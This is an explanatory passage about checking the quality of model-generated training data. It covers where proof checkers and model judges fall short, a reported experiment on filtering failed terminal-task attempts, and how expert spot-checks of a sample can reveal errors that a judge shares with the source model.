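A proof checker is the strictest of these checks because it tests every step of an argument, but it doesn't test whether the formal statement means what the developer intended. If a model misread the original question while translating it into formal language, even a correct proof would not reveal the mistake.

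Removing wrong answers doesn't always help the student much. *Terminal-Universe* (2026) compared models trained on records of a source model's attempts at tasks in a computer terminal, with and without the attempts that failed an automatic check. On one set of tasks, filtering made almost no difference (56.4 against 56.0). On a harder set, it raised the score from 53.2 to 55.4 with half as much data. Each score has a reported uncertainty of 2 to 3 points, so even the larger gain is tentative.

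Many kinds of data, such as summaries, advice and explanations of a student's mistake, can't be run to see whether they work. A developer can look up facts one at a time, but doing so for a million answers requires a reliable reference that covers them all.

Model judges are also weakest on much of this material. Lu and colleagues found the largest verifier gains in math, Sudoku and logic puzzles, where checking a solution is often easier than finding it. Gains were smaller on factual questions, because a judge needs much the same knowledge to check an answer as to give it. Developers therefore tend to have external checks for tasks that model judges already handle fairly well, but not for those where a shared misconception is most likely to get past the judge.

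When only a model can check the whole dataset, experts can still check a sample. In a sample of 200 accepted answers, they should find about 12 mistakes if the judge's errors are independent of the source's, as in the opening example, and about 28 if the judge accepts 60% of the source's mistakes. That difference is usually large enough to tell the two filters apart, provided the experts answer the questions themselves before seeing the models' answers.
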